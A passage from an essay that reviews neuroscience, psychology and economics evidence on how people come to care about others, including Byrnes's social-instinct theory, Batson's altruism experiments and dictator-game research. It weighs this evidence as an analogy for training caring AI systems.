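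Foresight is the more important part of the answer. People plan using the values they have now, not the ones they would have after ten dull visits. A visitor who notices their concern fading, and doesn't want it to, can bring old photographs, take another friend along or think about what the sick friend once did for them. In a similar example from *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, a man in the middle of a long campaign to prevent nuclear war would refuse a drug that made him blissfully content with the world as it is, because the campaign would then fail.

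Byrnes accepts that people sometimes do this, but he doesn't think it explains kindness. He argues in *Social drives 1* that a desire lasts only if it matches a real and persistent pattern in the rewards, and that the brain otherwise soon unlearns it. In the discussion under *Against empathy-by-default*, he points out that driving was illegal, dangerous and taboo for him throughout his childhood, yet he started driving without a second thought once he was old enough. He adds that teenagers are notorious for not being motivated by their parents' well-being, even while they still depend on it.

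These examples are a good argument against the idea that childhood rewards simply create permanent values. They are a weaker argument against the foresight explanation, which only requires a value to last long enough for its owner to act on it. But a small child can't plan to protect its values, so several years of ordinary learning would first have to produce and sustain a concern worth protecting.

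Shard theory is also compatible with a sympathy reward, since it describes how values develop from whatever rewards a brain has. The disagreement is about whether kindness needs a special reward like this, or whether sugar, warmth, smiles and a normal childhood are enough.

### How the brainstem could know that Zoe is unhappy

Byrnes published *Neuroscience of human social instincts* in 2024 and released a revised version as a preprint under the same title in May 2026. The work addresses how the part of the brain that the genome specifies could reward concern for someone called Zoe, when that part has no information about who she is or what her frown means.

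His answer begins with inborn detectors in the brainstem for faces, voices, human movement and touch. In his account, any of them can switch on a signal in the specified part that means roughly "I am thinking about a person". Predictors like those he uses to explain birdsong then learn which thoughts go with this signal and start to trigger it themselves. Fear of spiders works the same way. Seeing a spider makes people jittery, and later just being told that one is behind them has the same effect. Similarly, thinking about a friend who is far away can be enough to turn on the person signal.

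Other predictors learn from one's own body. Whenever people pay attention to how they feel, a predictor compares the feeling, as the cortex represents it, with what the body is doing. It learns almost trivial associations, for instance that the feeling of stress goes with a stressed body.

The crucial step takes a fraction of a second. Suppose you notice Zoe across the room, and the person signal comes on. Byrnes proposes that this signal briefly cuts off attention to your own body. The areas of your cortex that represent feelings can then settle on whatever fits your other thoughts, which are about Zoe. If she looks stressed, those areas represent stress. The predictor that learned from your own body responds as usual, and the specified part receives "stress" and "person" together. An inborn circuit can treat that combination as someone else's stress.

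Detecting Zoe's feelings has to stay separate from predicting her effect on you. If she is a tyrannical boss, another predictor, trained on what you see, will learn to predict that your own stress rises when she walks in. Byrnes therefore proposes at least two predictors for the same bodily state that take different inputs and learn at different times. He guesses that the one that detects Zoe's feelings is in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex, near the midline of the brain, and that the other is in the amygdala.

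On this account, inborn social drives can respond directly only to other people's feelings. The inborn part of the brain has signals for pain, pleasure and a racing heart. It has none for saxophones, so it can't use the information when you realise that Zoe is looking at one.

### Friends, enemies and admirers

How the specified part responds to the information depends on a setting that Byrnes calls the "friend (+) vs enemy (–)" parameter. If you regard Zoe as a friend, you get sympathy reward, which is positive when she is pleased and negative when she is displeased. If you regard her as an enemy, the signs change and her suffering pleases you. Several things probably affect the setting. Plain association may be one of them, since people tend to like those who were there when good things happened. If so, V in the earlier arithmetic would help determine whether w is positive or negative.

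The size of w depends on physiological arousal, the sudden alertness you feel when you notice someone who matters. You may feel equally warm towards a neighbour and a boss, but the boss's mood affects you more because more depends on it.

Approval reward comes from the same circuit. The circuit responds most strongly when someone gets your attention, for example by looking you in the eye or saying hello. The other person is nearly always thinking about you then, so their pleasure is largely about you. After many such moments, you want people to feel good when they think of you, which means you want to be liked and admired. *Social drives 1* arranges the possibilities in a grid.

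| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| You see them as a friend | Sympathy reward: you want them to feel good | Approval reward: you want them to think well of you |
| You see them as an enemy | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

Byrnes used to think that people want someone's approval in proportion to how much they like that person. He now thinks the desire depends more on how much seems to be at stake. His nine-year-old son craved his parents' laughter and admiration but had little interest in a four-year-old who idolised him.

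In Byrnes's experience, compassion and the desire for admiration often differ in strength within the same person, which is surprising if one circuit produces both. He attributes this to differences in when the circuit fires. Someone who reacts only to eye contact will mostly learn to want admiration, while someone who reacts to every distant voice will learn more compassion. If so, people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, should care more about status relative to compassion than others do, though Byrnes says he hasn't checked this.

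Sympathy reward has an obvious flaw. If a friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, helping is one way to stop the unpleasantness, but looking away also works and takes less effort. In the calculation where a visit was worthwhile at any weight above 0.4, the visitor couldn't just forget about the friend. Byrnes says the real puzzle is why anyone pays attention to a suffering friend at all. Part of his answer is that anxiety pulls people's attention back, and another part is that people enjoy imagining how compassionate they would look to others. If he is right, a wish for admiration like Chloe's may be helping to keep Anna's attention on the owner of the wallet.

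The reward also depends on how the other person seems to feel, which may not match what that person wants. Byrnes notes that this reward by itself would encourage people to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink. He thinks approval reward usually prevents this, because people care what the friend would think of them.

### Why learning doesn't cure people of sympathy

The main puzzle for this account is that brains are good at correcting mistakes. When a friend hits his thumb with a hammer, your own thumb is fine. After a few hundred events like that, a competent learner should have learned that other people's injuries don't harm it.

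*Against empathy-by-default* argues that people don't come to care about others automatically just because they model others with their own brains. A child who likes tofu may expect to like feta, which looks similar, but the first bite shows whether she does. You eating tofu and Ahmed eating tofu are also similar in some ways, but when Ahmed eats it, you taste nothing and stay hungry. Byrnes allows that a baby who enjoys hugs may briefly be pleased to see someone else get one, but he expects learning to remove that pleasure quickly unless some evolved mechanism prevents it.

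Byrnes proposes that the brain switches this learning on and off. The predictor that responds to Ahmed's pain receives corrections only while you are attending to your own body. You aren't doing that at the moment it responds to Ahmed, so the fact that your own thumb is fine doesn't correct it. Such a switch would also be useful outside social life. If a spider appeared while you were daydreaming about Taylor Swift, a brain that learned indiscriminately might make you afraid of Taylor Swift. Byrnes thinks the brainstem first forces your attention onto the spider and only then lets the predictor learn.

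That protects the predictor, but the brain might still learn that Ahmed's pain has no bad consequences for you. Byrnes answers that it does have one, because the thought of his pain triggers a real penalty inside your brain. *Social drives 1* makes the same point with the spider. Believing that a spider is nearby triggers a penalty even when you can't see it, so closing your eyes doesn't help. The part of the brain that learns what is good and bad keeps predicting displeasure at Ahmed's pain because the penalty keeps confirming the prediction.

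Byrnes extended this in 2025 with a story in which an all-powerful being secretly offers to give his wife a small bubble tea if he presses a button that vaporises a planet of billions of peaceful aliens. He would refuse, though no one would ever find out and he could never see or hear the aliens. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* suggests that the predictor behind the person signal learns only when the senses detect real people, so going a long time without faces or voices doesn't teach it to ignore those who are absent.

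In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he later writes that he had linked paused learning too closely to kindness. Pausing by itself produces phobias, like a fear of spiders that survives thousands of harmless encounters. The refusal is kind because the reward depends on believing that the aliens are happy. The correction seems right, and it makes the account more demanding, because evolution would have had to build a reward that responds to beliefs about other minds as well as a switch that protects it.

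A simpler explanation is that kindness keeps being rewarded. One person who replied to *Against empathy-by-default* argued that people get good reactions to kindness in almost every environment, so ordinary learning wouldn't remove it. That probably explains a lot of prosocial behaviour, but it fits Ben, who expected a favour from his mechanic, better than it fits Anna, because it doesn't explain why someone would refuse a secret offer.

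There is also evidence that experience can weaken the response to others' pain. In 2007 Yawei Cheng and colleagues scanned the brains of doctors who practised acupuncture while they watched needles go into people's skin. Regions that are active when people feel pain themselves became active in other viewers but not in the doctors. The doctors may have learned that needles do little harm, or learned to direct their attention elsewhere. Byrnes's account is compatible with either explanation, but the result means that learning can still weaken sympathy, despite whatever protects it.

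### Shared pain

Brain imaging supports the idea that people use their own feelings to register someone else's, though less than it once seemed to. In 2004 Tania Singer and colleagues scanned 16 women while each woman's partner sat next to the scanner. Both had an electrode on one hand, and a coloured arrow showed the woman which of them was about to get a shock and whether it would hurt. Parts of the anterior insula and anterior cingulate cortex, regions linked to how unpleasant pain is, became more active whether the pain was hers or her partner's. Only her own pain activated the regions that register its location and intensity. Women who scored higher on empathy questionnaires had stronger responses to their partner's pain.

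In 2016 Anjali Krishnan and colleagues found that the detailed pattern of brain activity that best predicted how much heat hurt people did not predict how bad people felt when they saw pictures of injured hands and feet. The pattern that best predicted the response to the pictures did not predict pain from heat either. Many people had concluded that empathising means feeling a version of the other person's pain, because some of the same brain regions respond to one's own pain and to the sight of someone else's. Critics pointed out that these regions respond to almost anything that demands attention, including loud noises. A scanner also measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue that each contain a huge number of cells, so two separate groups of cells can look like one.

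Other experiments, though, suggest some overlap between feeling pain and empathizing with another's pain. Markus Rütgen and colleagues reported in 2015 that a placebo people believed was a painkiller reduced both their own pain and their empathy for another person's. A drug that blocks the brain's natural opioids undid both effects. In 2019 Maria Carrillo and colleagues recorded from individual cells in the anterior cingulate cortex of rats. Some responded both when the rat was in pain and when it saw another rat get a shock. When the researchers silenced the region, rats froze less when another rat was in distress.

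Carrillo's result is probably the best evidence for this step, because it doesn't depend on blurred images. It is roughly what Byrnes would predict, since his account requires a predictor trained on one's own pain to respond to someone else's. But it doesn't show that either attention to the body or learning switches off at that moment. It also doesn't show what the animal wants. A torturer may register a victim's pain very accurately, and Byrnes's circuit uses the same information for spite.

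### Learning for someone else's benefit

In 2016, Patricia Lockwood and colleagues studied something closer to motivation. Volunteers in a scanner repeatedly chose between symbols and had to learn which usually paid out. In some rounds the winnings went to the volunteer, in others to another person, and in others to nobody. The researchers fitted an equation like the one for V above to the choices, with a separate learning rate for each kind of round.

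Volunteers learned to win money for someone else, though more slowly than for themselves. A region at the base of the anterior cingulate cortex signalled prediction errors only when the winnings went to the other person. More empathic volunteers learned faster in those rounds, and the response in that region was more specific to those rounds.

This is direct evidence that ordinary reward learning can work with another person's gains, which both accounts require. It doesn't show why those gains counted as rewards. The volunteers may have wanted the other person to have the money, wanted to be the kind of person who tries to help, or wanted the researchers to see them that way. An experiment that lasts about an hour also can't show whether such learning would continue for years without thanks.

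### Trapped rats

Experiments on rats show that upbringing can determine who gets help. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues put a rat in an arena with another rat trapped in a plastic tube, which the free rat could open from outside. In their 2014 study, albino rats freed albino strangers but generally left strangers of a black-hooded strain in the tube. After two weeks of sharing a cage with one hooded rat, they freed hooded strangers as well. The researchers also raised albino pups from birth among hooded rats. As adults, these rats freed hooded strangers but not strangers of their own strain.

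Both accounts can explain this, unlike an inborn preference for rats that look or smell like one's own family. Shard theory would emphasise that the rats' early rewards came from hooded companions, and any predictor of "friend" also had to learn from those companions. Chicks similarly become attached to whatever moves near them after hatching, but these rats extended the attachment to strangers of the same kind.

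The rats' motive is harder to establish. Alan Silberberg and colleagues argued in 2014 that the free rat simply wants company, and reported that door-opening depended on whether it led to contact with the trapped rat. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues replied in part with a 2016 experiment in which they gave rats midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety. The drugged rats mostly stopped freeing their companions, though they still opened the tube for chocolate. This suggests that the free rat helps because the trapped rat's distress upsets it. But a rat that opens the door because it is upset may be doing so for its own relief.

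*Neuroscience of human social instincts* also cites a 2015 experiment by Cristina Márquez and colleagues in which rats chose the arm of a T-shaped maze that helped another rat. Byrnes is cautious about such studies and says neither result requires his circuit. Rats may squeak in a certain way when they are happy, and other rats may find that squeak rewarding. A reward for hearing squeaks would be much cruder than a reward for believing that someone feels good, and it would stop when the other rat was out of earshot.

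### The cells nobody has found

Byrnes says he is less confident about each successive step. He regards the inborn detectors and the predictors as settled, feels "pretty good" about the role of attention and the brief reading of another's feelings, and calls the circuits for compassion and approval speculative and at best oversimplified. The experimental evidence weakens in roughly the same order. Newborns' interest in faces supports the detectors, and a great deal of research on fear supports the idea that learned cues can trigger inborn reactions. Carrillo's experiments on rats support the idea that one's own pain and another's share some machinery. The momentary loss of attention to one's body, the matching pause in learning and the friend-or-enemy setting are conjectures that fit everyday experience.

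Shard theory is also only partly supported. Neuroscientists have good evidence that reward strengthens the actions and cues that preceded it. But no one has followed a friendship from its first rewards to a stable concern and shown that foresight, rather than an innate drive, sustained the concern.

Researchers should be able to look for the parts missing from Byrnes's account. He guesses that the cells for the person signal are in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus, and suggests finding an inborn face detector, tracing where its outputs go and testing each destination. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain, which he expects within years, would make the tracing much easier. If researchers found the friend-or-enemy cells, they could switch them while an animal watched a companion in distress. On Byrnes's account, the animal would stop trying to end the distress and might start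 trying to cause it, although he knows of no evidence that rats go out of their way to be spiteful.

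## How reliably people come to care about others

Premise 2 is that growing up with crude inborn rewards reliably produces intrinsic care for at least some other people. It would be wrong if people helped each other constantly but almost always for reasons like Ben's, Chloe's or Dev's rather than Anna's. It would also be wrong if Anna's motive were real but rare, or confined to a few societies that happen to encourage it.

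### Elaine and the open door

The psychologist Daniel Batson spent about four decades testing whether anyone is like Anna. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes his experiments in detail. In one of the best known, from 1981, Batson and colleagues had 44 students watch a young woman called Elaine appear to get electric shocks. The students thought they were seeing her live, but they were watching a recording of an actor. After the second round, Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and each student then had the chance to take her place.

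The researchers told half the students that they could go home if they refused, and the other half that they would have to watch eight more rounds. Each student also read a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with answers either very similar to the student's own or very different, because people tend to feel more empathy for those who resemble them. This made four groups of 11 students.

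| Offered to take the shocks | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy (Elaine is different) | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy (Elaine is similar) | 91% | 82% |

Someone who helps only to end their own discomfort should leave when leaving is easy. Most of the students who had little in common with Elaine left, but 10 of the 11 who had a lot in common with her offered to take the shocks in her place anyway.

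In 2009 Eric Stocks and colleagues varied how easily people expected to put someone in distress out of their minds, and found that empathic people still helped when they expected forgetting to be easy. The experiment tested an objection from egoists, who think all motives are ultimately selfish. They can argue that empathic people help to spare themselves from thinking about the sufferer, which leaving the room wouldn't prevent.

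Batson's group also tested whether people help because they fear looking bad. Students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student hoping to find a friend, and could then offer to spend time with her. Some believed that Janet and the experimenter would know if they refused. Others replied in sealed envelopes and believed that Janet would never learn that meeting her had been an option. Students who had imagined how Janet felt offered more time than those who had read the notes objectively, even when a refusal would be secret. In a 1988 experiment, empathic people's mood improved when they learned that someone would not get shocks after all, whether or not they had helped prevent them. This is hard to explain if their goal was to be the rescuer.

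When the researchers described Elaine's shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", even students who felt a lot of empathy for her tended to leave if they could. This suggests that care for a stranger is fairly weak after a few minutes' acquaintance, though the students may still have cared about Elaine but wanted even more to leave.

The groups were also small, but in 2018 William McAuliffe and colleagues tested the link between empathy and helping in an online study of 680 people and found clear support for it. Their result makes it much more likely that empathy leads people to help, but it is weaker evidence about why.

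### Helping someone who feels like part of you

Batson had raised empathy for Elaine by making her similar to the person watching, but similarity might also lead the watcher to see part of themselves in her. In 1997, Cialdini, Brown and colleagues proposed in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* that this is why people help those they feel close to. If so, the help is partly directed at the self.

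In the first of three studies, 90 students each imagined that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative had just lost their apartment. The students chose how much they would do to help, from nothing or giving the person a copy of an apartment guide to having the person come to stay. They also rated their empathy and their sense of "oneness" with the person. To rate oneness, they picked one of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles and said how far they would use the word "we". Empathy predicted helping, but it no longer did once the researchers took oneness into account. The other two studies had the same result.

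Cialdini and colleagues also criticised Batson's overall method. He ruled out one selfish motive at a time, each in a different situation, so another selfish motive might have been at work in each experiment. For example, guilt might have played a part in the experiment that excluded social disapproval.

Batson and colleagues replied the same year with two experiments meant to fix methodological problems in the oneness studies, and the effect of empathy on helping reappeared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a conceptual reply. A woman of 30 who saves for her old age is acting selfishly because she and the old woman are literally the same person, but nobody who chooses a picture of overlapping circles to describe a friendship believes that they and the friend are one person. Cialdini's group had made a similar point, writing that only conceptual identities merge and that nobody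 feels a friend's stubbed toe as their own. It is then unclear why the help should count as selfish, since someone who feels a friend's eviction almost as their own loss still wants the friend to have somewhere to live.

Cialdini's group also argued that closeness and similarity are cues to shared genes. One later result fits this poorly. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) describes an experiment in which people read about Kayla, who was described as a student, a child, a dog or a puppy. On a scale from 1 to 7, average concern was 4.25 for the student, 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. The dog and the puppy both scored higher than the student, although a dog shares fewer of a reader's genes than another human does and is less like the reader in nearly every way. The essay's explanation is that concern for strangers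 is parental care extended beyond one's own children. If so, it would be a good example of an imprecise inborn signal leading to generosity, although this explanation doesn't account for the puppy scoring lower than the adult dog.

### Explanations still standing

These experiments don't rule out every selfish explanation. Sealed envelopes keep a student's choice secret from Janet and the professor, but a student who believes in an all-knowing God may still expect punishment for refusing, perhaps more so when the person in need arouses pity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has systematically tested this. Other explanations are neither selfish nor altruistic. People may want to comply with a norm for its own sake, in which case the person they help is almost incidental. Or they may help from habit, because helping was rewarded in the past, without wanting anything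 at the time.

Habit and norms matter more than belief in God for the argument about AI, because a trained system could easily have either. A habit of helping might fail when the usual cues are missing, and a norm covers only the situations its makers thought of. Batson's experiments put people in unusual situations with a stranger, which makes habit alone a less plausible explanation. But they do little to show whether people helped out of concern for the stranger or because they wanted to do what a decent person does.

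The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz argue that a desire for someone else's good has a "taint" of egoism if it was learned through reward, because the learner has it only as a result of having benefited. The taint concerns only the desire's origin, not its aim, and they still count the desire as altruistic, in a category they call non-classical. Anna's desire would probably be in that category, as would any similar desire in an AI trained by reward.

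### Preferring not to know

The best evidence against an optimistic reading comes from economics. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had people choose between two options. Option A paid the chooser $6 and another person $1, and option B paid them $5 each. When people saw all four amounts, 74 percent chose B, giving up $1 so that the other person would get $4 more.

In a second version, people saw only their own payments. The other person's payments were either the same as before or swapped between A and B, which made A best for both people. People could find out which by clicking a button for free, but 44 percent never did. Where the two people's interests conflicted, only 37 percent chose B.

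Among those who faced a conflict and looked, 75 percent chose B, about the same share as among people who had known from the start. Everyone who faced a conflict and did not look took the $6. If the two groups were otherwise alike, then of every 100 people, about 26 would have been selfish in any case, 37 were fair even with an excuse available, and another 37 were fair only when they had no excuse. That last group resembles Chloe, except that they may want to keep a good opinion of themselves rather than someone else's good opinion of them.

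Tara Larson and Monica Capra wondered whether people avoided information simply because they were too lazy to click. In their experiment, reported in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009), looking and not looking each required opening a folder, and not even the experimenters could find out who had chosen what. The share of fair choices fell from 78 percent to 22 percent when people could choose not to look. Only 27 people made these choices, so the exact size of the fall is unreliable, but later work has confirmed its direction. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis of such experiments with 6,531 participants, found that 40 percent avoided easily available information and that the option of ignorance reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points.

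That is less than half the drop in the original experiment. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), a review of what leads people to avoid learning how their choices affect others, reports rates of ignorance from 16 to 73 percent across 14 studies. Fewer people stay ignorant when they have to actively choose to, and fewer still when the information appears unless they decline it. Some who don't look may just not be paying attention. Grossman and Hua also note that people often seek such information when it won't make them feel obliged to act.

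Avoiding the information makes sense only for someone it would bother, since a purely selfish person could read it and take the $6 anyway. These experiments therefore suggest that most people have some motive to be fair, but that in many of them it is weak enough, or concerned enough with self-image, that they avoid information that would trigger it. This is a problem for the robustness that premise 3 requires, but less of a problem for premise 2, which doesn't require people to care about an anonymous stranger in a laboratory.

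### Toddlers, clothes pegs and puppets

If inborn rewards lead to care without much help from culture, signs of it should appear early in life. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested 24 children aged 18 months. An adult stranger dropped a clothes peg while hanging up washing and tried but failed to reach it, or tried to put magazines into a cupboard with its doors closed. Twenty-two of the children helped at least once, usually within seconds and before he had looked at them or asked for help. When he instead threw the peg down on purpose, they rarely picked it up. Later studies found that toddlers would leave a new toy or climb over obstacles to help, and that they helped even with no parent in the room.

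These children may already have been praised often for helping, and the experiments don't rule out that they wanted more praise. But children seem to start managing their reputations carefully only some years later. In a 2008 experiment by the same two psychologists, 20-month-olds who had received a toy for helping later helped less than those who had received nothing. Simple association predicts that the rewarded children would lose some interest when the toys stopped, but not that they would end up less helpful than children who had never received one. One explanation is credit assignment. The toy may have strengthened the thought of getting a toy, which then displaced the child's earlier reason for helping. This suggests that training kindness with the wrong reward can be less effective than giving no reward.

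Claims about younger babies have not held up as well. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that seemed to be trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the babies were then offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. The study became famous as evidence that morality begins before babies can talk.

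Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants chose the helper. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports a much larger attempt, the fourth project of the ManyBabies network, in which 37 laboratories tested 1,018 babies and got usable results from 567. In the social version, 49 percent chose the helper, about what chance would produce.

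Hamlin's group still defends the idea. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) tested 141 babies over video calls in three experiments, using a different story in which one puppet returned a dropped ball and another took it away. Babies looked longer at a puppet that always helped than at one that always hindered, but the preference became unreliable or disappeared if a puppet behaved out of character even once. Woo and colleagues also cite meta-analyses that still find an overall preference for helpers when the failed replications are included. Meta-analyses of small published studies tend to exaggerate effects, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, so the result from the 567 babies probably deserves more weight. If babies do prefer helpers, the preference is small or depends on the scene.

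If babies do not in fact prefer helpers, Premise 2 is only slightly weaker. The premise is about what people are like after years of learning, not at six months, and a baby who does prefer helpers may only be choosing useful company.

### Who minds an unequal share

Fairness develops later and less uniformly. In 2015 Peter Blake and colleagues reported on 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. The children in each pair sat on opposite sides of an apparatus holding sweets. One of them could pull a green handle to give each child the sweets on their side, or a red handle to tip all the sweets into a bowl so that neither child got any.

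In all seven societies studied, children came to reject offers that gave them one sweet and the other child four, preferring to get nothing. Older children also rejected offers that gave them four and the other child one, but only in Canada, the United States and Uganda. Envy or a dislike of being treated as less important would explain the first kind of refusal, so it may involve no concern for anyone else. Only in the second kind does a child give up sweets to prevent an unfairness to somebody else.

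### Dividing money with strangers

Among adults, the simplest test is the dictator game, in which one person receives some money and decides how much, if any, to give to another. In 2011 Christoph Engel combined the results of 616 versions of the game from more than a hundred papers. On average people gave about 28 percent of the money. About 36 percent of people gave nothing, 17 percent split the money equally and 5 percent gave it all away.

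Small changes to the game have large effects on giving. Giving nearly vanished in an experiment where people had earned the money by answering quiz questions and knew that nobody could identify them. When Edward Lazear and colleagues let people pay a small fee to avoid the game, the proportion who shared fell from 61 to 23 percent. In versions where people could also take money from the other player, many did, and giving dropped considerably. Much of the generosity in the standard game therefore seems to come from people's sense of what is appropriate in that situation.

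How people share with others depends on where they live. In research that Joseph Henrich and colleagues published in 2005, anthropologists ran a bargaining game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses the offer, both get nothing. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money, among groups such as the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, to 57 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who cannot hunt alone and divide each catch by elaborate rules. Some Au and Gnau players in Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there puts the receiver under an obligation. When Orma herders in Kenya played a game about contributing to a common pot, they quickly named it after *harambee*, the local custom of collecting money for things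 like schools. Offers were generally higher in societies where people bought and sold more and had to do more work together.

A second round, published in 2010, involved more than 2,000 people in 15 societies. The researchers measured how much of its food each household bought instead of growing, hunting or gathering it. In the dictator game, going from a society with no market food and a local religion to one that bought all its food and followed a world religion, such as Islam or Christianity, was associated with giving a share about 23 percentage points larger. People in larger communities were also more willing to pay to punish unfair players. These are correlations, and fair-minded people may find it easier to build markets. People used to shops may also know how to behave towards a stranger when cash is involved, while others treat the game as a windfall. Either way, some human upbringings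 produce more fairness to an anonymous partner than others.

### Seventeen thousand wallets

In a field experiment published in 2019, Alain Cohn and colleagues had assistants hand in 17,303 wallets at the front desks of banks, hotels, museums, police stations and similar places in 355 cities in 40 countries. The assistants said they had found the wallet in the street and were in a hurry. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a shopping list, a key and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held the equivalent of about $13.

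Among employees given a lost wallet, 40 percent wrote to the owner when it held no money and 51 percent when it did. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where some wallets held about $94, the figure rose to 72 percent for those wallets. Most people asked to predict the results thought that money would tempt employees to keep the wallet.

Cohn's group included the key to isolate concern for the owner, which is roughly Anna's motive, because a key is valuable only to its owner. In those three countries, employees were about 9 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key than one with the same money and no key. Cohn's group thought the rest of the pattern came largely from people not wanting to see themselves as thieves, which they would feel more strongly with more money at stake. Dev's motive seems to have mattered little, because the presence of security cameras or colleagues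 did not explain who reported a wallet.

The share of people who emailed the owner of a lost wallet ranged from 14 percent in China to 76 percent in Switzerland. Part of that gap comes from counting only emails, because people in different countries show concern in different ways. When a Chinese team repeated the study and published the results in 2023, about as few people as before sent an email, but far more had kept the wallet safe for the owner to collect, which makes sense if you expect the owner to come back.

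### What hardly varies

Nearly all the large differences between societies are in how people treat strangers, and there is much less variation in how they treat people they already know. In a 2023 study, Giovanni Rossi and colleagues analysed video recordings of everyday life in eight languages on five continents, including villages in Laos, Ghana and Ecuador. Someone asked for a small favour, such as passing a knife, about once every two minutes. People complied about seven times as often as they refused, and when they refused they usually gave a reason. These rates differed little from place to place. The recordings show that helping the people around you is normal in very different cultures, but they don't measure how deep the concern goes, because passing a knife takes almost no effort.

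The best-known supposed exception has not held up. In 1972 the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who had lived with the Ik of Uganda during a severe famine, described them as a people without love who laughed at the misfortunes of others and abandoned their children. Cathryn Townsend and colleagues worked among them in better times and reported in 2020 that the Ik were about as generous in experimental games as people elsewhere. Extreme hunger can evidently suppress much of people's kindness, but it had not removed the Ik's capacity for it.

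People also differ within each society. A survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries by Armin Falk and colleagues found that willingness to give, like the other preferences it measured, varies more among individuals within a country than between country averages. A small minority, including people with psychopathy, seem to care about almost nobody. So premise 2 is well supported if "some other people" means friends and family and "reliably" means in most people. The games and the wallets don't support the broader claim that most people treat everyone fairly.

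### Inborn drives, culture and enforcement

Whether children become kind mainly through inborn drives or through upbringing affects what an AI developer would have to copy. In "AI is easy to control", Pope and Belrose wrote that parents have only crude and error-prone tools for shaping children into kind adults, yet those tools work strikingly well. Byrnes thinks this mixes up two explanations. One is that people have inborn drives to be kind, to fit in and to imitate those they admire. The other is that parents and society shape children with rewards and punishments. He mostly believes the first. He thinks parents who take credit for a child's kindness are a little like parents who take credit for the child's four-chambered heart, though he accepts that parents can do a lot of damage through malnutrition, isolation or lead poisoning.

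If Byrnes is right, a developer who gives an AI good examples and corrects its mistakes, as parents do, is copying the less important part of how people come to care about others. The twin studies that Miller cited give Byrnes some support, since they usually find that a shared household matters less than genes. But most twin studies compare families within one society, where nearly everyone shares the same markets, laws and religions, so they can't detect the effects of these shared influences and could be misleading. For example, in a village where everyone speaks Lao, differences in parenting hardly affect which language children speak, even though the children learn every word of it from other people.

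The age at which children's sharing starts to differ between societies also suggests a large role for culture. Bailey House and colleagues (2013) gave 326 children from six societies, aged 3 to 14, a choice between keeping two rewards and sharing them equally with another child. Young children in all six societies followed a similar pattern, becoming less willing to share at a cost to themselves as they got older. From middle childhood, their choices moved towards those of adults in their own society. This looks more like a shared starting point followed by local learning than an inborn sense of fairness that simply matures.

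In *Innateness in Mind*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers combines inborn and learned influences. He uses "innate" to mean only "unlearned" and stresses that innate traits can change. For example, people are born disliking bitter tastes, but many grow up to enjoy coffee. His main thesis is that human nature is mostly a set of abilities and motives for acquiring culture, including ways of learning to feel as others do about what is good and bad. On this view, dividing the credit into percentages is a mistake, because the inborn part works by making children absorb the rest from their culture.

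Approval reward would make what people value depend on local custom. A child who wants the adults she admires to think well of her will come to value sharing a catch in one place and returning a stranger's wallet in another, though the inborn drive is the same. Sympathy reward depends less on custom, because a miserable friend looks much the same everywhere. If Byrnes's two drives exist, they could explain why concern for friends varies little across societies while fairness to strangers varies a lot, but no one has tested this explanation.

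The effect of enforcement is easier to isolate, because enforcement is sometimes absent. Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations could ignore New York parking tickets without penalty. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel counted about 150,000 unpaid tickets over five years. Diplomats from some countries, such as Kuwait, collected well over a hundred each per year, while those from Norway and Sweden had none. Diplomats from countries with more corruption generally had more unpaid tickets. When the city began taking away offenders' diplomatic plates, violations fell by about 98 percent.

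Parking is a minor matter and involves obedience more than concern, but this case separates the effects of culture and enforcement, which usually act together. Without enforcement, some people still behaved as they had learned to at home, so culture can guide behaviour without a threat behind it. Many of the others had obeyed almost entirely because of the threat. Much everyday decency towards strangers presumably depends on enforcement in the same way, so ordinary behaviour in a well-policed city is a poor measure of how much people care. AI developers who cite the generally good conduct of adults are therefore citing a result that required inborn drives, a society with working norms and, in many cases, somebody to check.

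## People in whom concern for others does not develop

Some people grow up in stable homes, with normal intelligence and the same laws and customs as everyone around them, and still care about almost nobody. The most extreme of them have psychopathy, a personality pattern of shallow emotion, lack of guilt and little concern for others. The prevalence of such people gives a rough failure rate for the process in premise 2, in which lifetime learning under crude rewards produces care. Learning why they turn out this way may show which parts of that process are essential.

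### What the checklist counts

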